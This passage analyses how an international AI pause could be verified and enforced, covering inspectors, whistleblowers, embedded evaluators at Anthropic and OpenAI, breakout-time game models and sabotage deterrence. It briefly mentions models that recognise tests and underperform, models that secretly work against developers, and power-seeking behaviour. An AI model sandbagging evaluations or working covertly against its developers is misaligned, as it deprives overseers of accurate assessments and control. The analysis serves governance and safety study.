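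The claim that governments could start without new technology seems right for large runs at declared companies, but it is much weaker for small experiments and hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja also consider how one country could respond if the other refused inspections or later withdrew. It could use export controls, sabotage chip suppliers or launch cyberattacks on training runs. These measures might slow the rival, but they would be hostile acts rather than verification, and they could start the kind of conflict an agreement is meant to avoid.

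### Which people and activities would inspectors watch?

Scher lists 28 methods for checking research and the use of AI, including some that mainly prevent violations. He leaves open exactly which research governments should ban.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software, advance registration of research |
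| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask AI models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting model weights, algorithms and training data from theft |

He considers three kinds of violator: a government running a secret project, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or small groups working on their own. Established companies would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Resident auditors have a precedent in American nuclear power plants, where the regulator has stationed full-time inspectors since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. Such statements would be cheap but would do little against a company or government good at keeping secrets.

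Some methods check the results of research instead of the research itself. If an agreement had frozen both compute and algorithms, an unexpectedly capable new model would suggest a violation. Inspectors could test for this with little access to the company's records, but they would need access to the model. AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may underperform, so a poor score would not prove that a model was weak.

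Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated review of code and AI use to work best in declared companies. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A whistleblower could reveal a project too small for satellites to find. Scher would offer whistleblowers money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud. The commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the whole family might matter more than money to someone inside a dictatorship.

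The Soviet biological weapons program had a huge staff, yet it ran for well over a decade before senior scientists defected. That is a discouraging precedent for relying on insiders to expose a secret AI project in China. Such a project might need only a few dozen people, whom the government could choose carefully and keep from traveling. Chinese researchers who work abroad or have foreign colleagues would be easier to reach, but they would be the least likely to be chosen.

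Americans have more ways to expose wrongdoing, through Congress, journalists and the courts, but an employee of a classified American project who gave classified information to a Chinese inspector would be committing a serious crime. American law lets intelligence employees take complaints to an inspector general or to certain committees of Congress. Unless the United States changed the law to protect reports to the treaty's inspectors, China would have to trust those American officials to pass on the warning. China would need a similar law, and the United States would have even less reason to believe that people could safely use it.

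Employees can be afraid to speak even when no state secrets are involved. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outsiders.

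Inspectors could interview researchers to check whether their accounts agree with one another and with the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but an official's presence could keep the researcher from talking. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists privately, even outside the country with their families, but few scientists agreed to speak without an official or a tape recorder in the room. American researchers on a classified project would need their government's permission to answer. Better lie detectors might help, but the polygraph tests that the CIA gives its staff have not proved reliable for screening.

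Intelligence agencies could look for secret research without the other government's permission. They could follow payments, recruit sources, or pose as a secret project hiring researchers and see who applies. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, so a classified American AI project might not stay hidden from China for long. American spies have had serious trouble in China, which killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012, according to US officials. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than earlier weapons programs, because only chips and data centers have much of a physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them.

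A tip is most useful when inspectors can follow it up. Scher proposes that an international judge accepted by the host country issue search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Under an AI agreement, governments would probably need to request such inspections early and routinely, so that a request would not amount to a public accusation.

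### What have embedded evaluators done so far?

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, are the nearest thing to resident inspectors at a frontier company. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

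METR followed on October 15. Six of its employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds the design of its models, customer data and legally protected information. It cannot veto METR's findings but can remove certain confidential details, and METR can publicly object. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has a narrower role and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

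OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four organizations:

| Organization | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's safety tests after training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

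In September, Sam Altman promised access like an employee's, but the arrangement is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

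Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the findings are unfavorable. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A treaty inspector would have to check that kind of compliance.

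OpenAI's evaluators have only just begun, and the most revealing results so far come from a separate METR study at Anthropic that began before the embedded program. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

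The study showed the value of access. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which it had promised stronger precautions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that threshold, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

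But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. With evidence this uncertain, an agreement that banned companies from doubling their speed of research would be very hard to enforce, even if they cooperated fully. Inspectors could more easily check a rule about specific actions, such as a ban on AI systems starting training runs without human approval.

Outsiders cannot easily check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem but said the details could show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment,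 and Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit chosen by an American company.

The companies also decide what their evaluators may examine, and can end the arrangement. They have some interest in helping because they are looking for dangers in their own models, but a government hiding a violation would have no such interest. Embedded evaluators are not searching for secret projects elsewhere, either. A future inspectorate can still learn from these programs how many people it needs, which records are useful and how to settle disputes over redactions.

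### What would monitoring cost scientists and everyone else?

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, or suppress legitimate research through badly written rules. The damage would depend largely on how precisely the agreement defined the forbidden work. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might also help a frontier developer, and safety researchers often need to study how models become more capable. If scientists could not tell whether a project was forbidden, many would avoid the subject.

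Researchers in the restricted fields might have to register their plans and submit results for review before publication. Some might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. The United States already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret even when a private citizen invents them, but it has struggled to apply that rule to publishers. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. AI researchers are used to sharing papers and code online, and a censor would have even less chance of recalling those.

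Whole-lab inspection is also dangerous because foreign officials would read employees' messages. A Chinese-born researcher in California might worry about relatives in China if an inspector from Beijing saw a political remark. American inspectors in Shenzhen could use private messages to find people to recruit as spies, and China would have good reason to suspect them of it. Inspectors could limit the harm by searching only work accounts, letting software screen the messages first, and keeping only what is relevant to compliance. They would still need permission to read more when something looked suspicious.

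Once AI models can do the banned research, inspectors would have to watch how people use them, which could affect many more people than the tens of thousands of frontier researchers. One of Scher's methods would scan every question and answer on monitored chips, including ordinary customers' chatbot conversations. Many AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be a small technical change. Proving to a foreign government that the scan covered everything would be much harder, and handing over the conversations as proof would be a far greater loss of privacy. Letting most chips run only approved models that could not do the research would avoid much of this scanning, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that a model lacks the ability.

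## How long would an agreement hold if someone cheated?

Breakout time is the time between the start of cheating and the point at which the cheat gains what the agreement exists to prevent. An agreement can survive cheating only if

time to detect the violation + time to respond < breakout time.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to train a banned model. Inspectors find it after six months, and the other government takes two months to confirm the finding and two more to act. The government then acts two months before training would finish. If better algorithms shorten the project to eight months, the same response comes two months too late.

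Governments can easily underestimate how long they will take to respond to cheating. The United States took five years to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### How much breakout time is enough?

The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. *AI Breakout Time: A Mechanism for an Enforceable AI Pause*, an essay written shortly before the September 2026 summit, proposes a similar target for AI. Governments would decide which abilities are gravely dangerous, such as doing AI research fully autonomously or carrying out a biological attack. They would then limit models enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones.

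The essay calls for such a wide margin because AI progress speeds itself up. A model that is most of the way to a dangerous ability can help its users build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one, which would still give governments time to react, but an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months, which might not.

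This target may already be out of reach with today's models. The essay estimates that AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's best models. But open-weight models, which the essay puts six to eight months behind, would survive. A government also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since, as Barnett points out, ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and in many saved versions.

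Governments could also lengthen breakout time by allowing each developer fewer chips. The essay's guess is that pausing at GPT-6's level might give about the same breakout time as pausing at the level of the weaker Fable 5.0 and allowing twice as many chips. Limiting chips seems more practical than deleting models, because inspectors can count chips.

### Why a pause gets harder to protect

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how breakout time changes while two countries keep their promise to pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and each country's research capacity grows with the square root of its compute. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists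 in every field.

The follower makes progress through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ (delta) of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Unlike in the earlier formula for a lone slowdown, the follower keeps learning from the leader's existing work after the leader stops, though it has less to learn as the gap closes. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that the follower would take about 12 months to catch a halted leader. This requires 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to come from the leader, a figure derived from the assumed 12 months rather than measured.

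If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more compute from its first day, so it reaches the level at which the leader paused sooner. Taking ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later.

| Month of the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months until it catches up | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
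|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The last three columns come from a game with invented payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating will restart its own program because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and without that threat inspections would not deter cheating.

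Monitoring produces a finding at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that is caught ends up in a race. Cheating stops being attractive once

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. At a rate of m findings per month, it costs each country 27m, while avoiding a race gains each country 1.5. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Monitoring can stay within this limit and still deter cheating only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, even if nobody has cheated.

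In the game, surprisingly weak inspections can deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a rational government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Officials who feared a catastrophe would want better odds. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for in this example.

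### What would this mean for a five-year pause?

Gan's example is a 36-month pause. The paper does not estimate when cooperation would stop being worthwhile under Plan A's five-year pause, and concludes only that the terms would determine whether this happened before the pause ended. Scheduling a longer pause would not help by itself. In a variant with a 72-month pause and AI progress that takes twice as long, cooperation still stops being worthwhile at month 19.1. With the example's figures, a five-year pause would therefore need better terms by then, with more than three years left.

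| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

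These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The finding that growing compute shortens the response time is more dependable. This is another reason to limit chip production during a long pause, since catch-up time in the model would stop falling if the stock of chips stopped growing.

Gan may be too pessimistic about secret projects. In the model, the cheater runs its normal research program, as if inspectors did not limit its chips. If they limited the secret project to 1 percent of the chips it would otherwise use, its own research would run at a tenth of its normal speed. The catch-up time would then rise from about 15 months to 35 under the constant-speed formula, which leaves out growth in compute.

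The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats for all 36 months and the leader doesn't respond, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centers.

Fear of a dangerous race gives countries a reason to cooperate, but it can also weaken the threat to resume racing that deters cheating. Under the risks Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month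 10.4.

### What if algorithms keep improving?

Governments can cap chip production more easily than they can stop people from finding better algorithms. As calculated earlier, 800 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years about 30 H100s (800 ÷ 27) could train an equally capable model, also in a year.

Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the upper end, a cheat could fit within MIRI's 16-chip exemption in less than a year.

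| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent | 714 | 569 | About 35 years |
| 3 times | 267 | 30 | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 80 | Less than 1 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 13 | Less than 1 | 11 to 12 months |

The top row uses the upper end of Scher's guess about progress under a research ban. A ban would probably slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

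Leaks would still happen, so the limits would have to be adjustable. In the breakout-time essay's example, someone publishes a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient, and the authority might then order developers to destroy their best permitted model and return to the previous one. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China, whichever had more to lose from such a change, could veto it.

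### Are governments losing the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett argues that by the time governments want to restrain AI, they may no longer be able to. He lists 15 developments that could make restraint impossible or much harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| How reversible? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; entirely new methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one that can sustain itself |
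| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing or new chips; training across many small sites; failed research bans; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; company influence; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

A dangerous model is hard to undo because it can run on only a few chips. Once one existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used even small groups of chips.

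Barnett recommends five steps that would preserve the option without stopping anyone's work:

- Find existing chips, curb smuggling, and require new chips to report their location in order to function. Small buyers would rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chipmaking concentrated, and allow exports of the equipment only to places likely to accept inspections.
- Pay for chip monitoring that can withstand attacks by a government.
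- Make companies report their models' abilities, safety incidents and hardware, and protect whistleblowers.
- Have the United States and China exchange information about their large data centers and internal models.

He admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. That is a good reason to act early, but it also makes the claim that time is running out hard to test, and the same argument would have supported the same advice several years ago. The case for the five steps doesn't depend on the exact date, though, because most of them would also help governments enforce export controls or investigate accidents, and they would cost far less than a pause.

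### What could the other side do about a violation?

A challenge inspection could confirm a suspicion within days if the accused country let inspectors in. If it refused, the others would have to act on incomplete evidence.

Cutting off a cheating country's supply of chips would limit its future growth but leave it with the chips it already had. A project that needed only 800 hidden chips could carry on. The United States could also make this threat more easily than China could, because it and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. China could retaliate by restricting raw materials such as rare earths, but this would not stop an American project quickly either.

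Trade and financial sanctions are likely to be even slower. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program in 2006, more than eight years before the 2015 deal. Sanctions on the United States or China would also badly hurt the countries imposing them.

Resuming development is the fastest response short of an attack, because a government can order it alone and the chips are already in place. It helps if the main danger is falling behind. If the countries agreed to pause because neither could control more advanced AI, resuming would protect one country's position while increasing the danger to both.

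This is why some proposals include force. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on MIRI's research, discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. MIRI's draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say narrow airstrikes should be a last resort, after diplomacy has failed, and should end once the threat is gone. They think including these actions in the treaty would deter violations and let it set rules against misusing force. But the main parties would both have nuclear weapons, and a treaty cannot make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed country.

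### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence by sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and because every country would expect this, none would try to gain such power. The proposal also calls for agreed steps of escalation, data centers built far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

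*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks, from hacking and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centers or chip factories. Choussat and Khoja's article for AI Frontiers adds attacks modeled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Deterrence could work without any attacks if the threat made countries restrain themselves. It would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work.

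Such work is hard to detect, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates how hard. Satellites can reveal a large data center, but not whether the researchers inside have made a breakthrough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that progress will reach a point rivals can notice in time to intervene and prevent superintelligence. If the crucial progress came from a better algorithm tested on a few chips, rivals might see no sign of it.

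A comparison with nuclear weapons shows why timing matters so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. The value of victory would have to exceed

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π (pi) is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With invented values of 5 for I and 100 for D, victory must be worth 17 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, but 950 if the chance is 10 percent. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low. The loser of an AI race might have no such protection, because the paper assumes that the winner would dominate it in every field. MAIM tries to avoid this by striking before the rival finishes, so everything depends on noticing in time.

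Countries would also need to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. Both supporters and critics warned that the more precisely a rule defined the line, for example as a test score, the less closely it would match the danger. One former frontier-lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A vague line would match the danger better, but a government could cross it by accident or claim that its rival had.

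The most serious objection to deterrence is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* notes that for deterrence to work, both countries would have to believe an attack was likely if they continued. A government that thought its rival was bluffing would continue, and the rival would then have to attack or back down. Better chips and algorithms would also make projects easier to hide, so deterrence would probably be temporary. And each country would want AI that strongly favored its own side while it policed the other, which could encourage dangerous, power-seeking behavior in the models. But the paper acknowledges that deterrence could allow more time for safety research and that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of war.

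Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that superintelligence would create these tensions with or without MAIM. It argues that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a lasting advantage, so governments should make the likely threats clearer and more stable. This is a fair answer to the view that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger of sabotage, but it is a less convincing reason to rely on sabotage, because clearer threats do not make a hidden project easier to detect.

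An agreement would strengthen deterrence because inspections would give both sides information that outside surveillance misses, and agreed limits would define what counts as a violation. Barnett doubts that leaders would always be willing to use force, but thinks those worried enough to restrain their own country would probably enforce the rules on others.

### False alarms and unclear evidence

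In Gan's game, every finding of cheating is correct. Real inspectors would also raise false alarms, and when cheating is rare, those could outnumber the true ones. Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance of seriously cheating in any year, and inspectors raise an alarm in 80 percent of the years when it cheats and 10 percent of the years when it does not. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. A government that retaliated after every alarm would punish an innocent country about 70 percent of the time.

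A second, independent check with the same accuracy would confirm 32 of the true alarms and about 10 of the false ones, so about 77 percent of confirmed alarms would be true. But if the check took two months, the government would have two months less to respond.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then check more chips or interview more employees at the suspicious site. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a plant. If doubts remained, the inspected country could show inspectors more than a pass-or-fail result, and eventually let them read the code.

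In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips and give the inspectors more time, but it would be very expensive and would not affect hidden chips. A country might also invent suspicions to shut down its rival's industry, though compensation for mistaken shutdowns would discourage that.

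Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties when the evidence is unclear. Otherwise, a country could commit many small violations, each with an innocent explanation, that add up to a large one.

The threat of sabotage would make false alarms more dangerous. Large training runs can break down every few hours without being attacked, as Meta's did, so a company might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, or the reverse. A frightened government could retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

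### Is restraint safer under an agreement than alone?

A country that stops alone knows its rival is still working, and in Gan's example it loses its lead after 12 months. If both sides instead keep an agreement for those 12 months, the country still has its whole lead, and a rival that starts cheating at that point needs another 8.6 months to catch up.

If the rival cheats from the first day and nobody notices, the agreement protects the leader no better than stopping alone would. The leader could even be worse off, because it might relax its intelligence work. But a rival hiding from inspectors would probably have far fewer chips than one racing openly.

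Gan also estimates the risk of catastrophe, starting from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the leader's full-speed development alone would carry a 75 percent risk. Gan assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level ends the danger from both countries.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29 percent |
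| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7 percent |

In the first year, pausing together is hardly safer than pausing alone. The agreement helps mainly because both countries can pause for longer without the follower overtaking the leader. Much of this benefit disappears if the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes, because the follower still has to complete its own development with less safety research. In that case, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

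Slowing down alone can also make the world less safe. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use models from several months earlier, much like Amodei's compulsory wait. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own development from 75 to 68 percent but raises the total risk from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are very powerful and the follower can catch up. Limiting research to 5 percent of the leader's compute throughout and devoting 25 percent to safety cuts the total risk to 41 percent and keeps the leader ahead.
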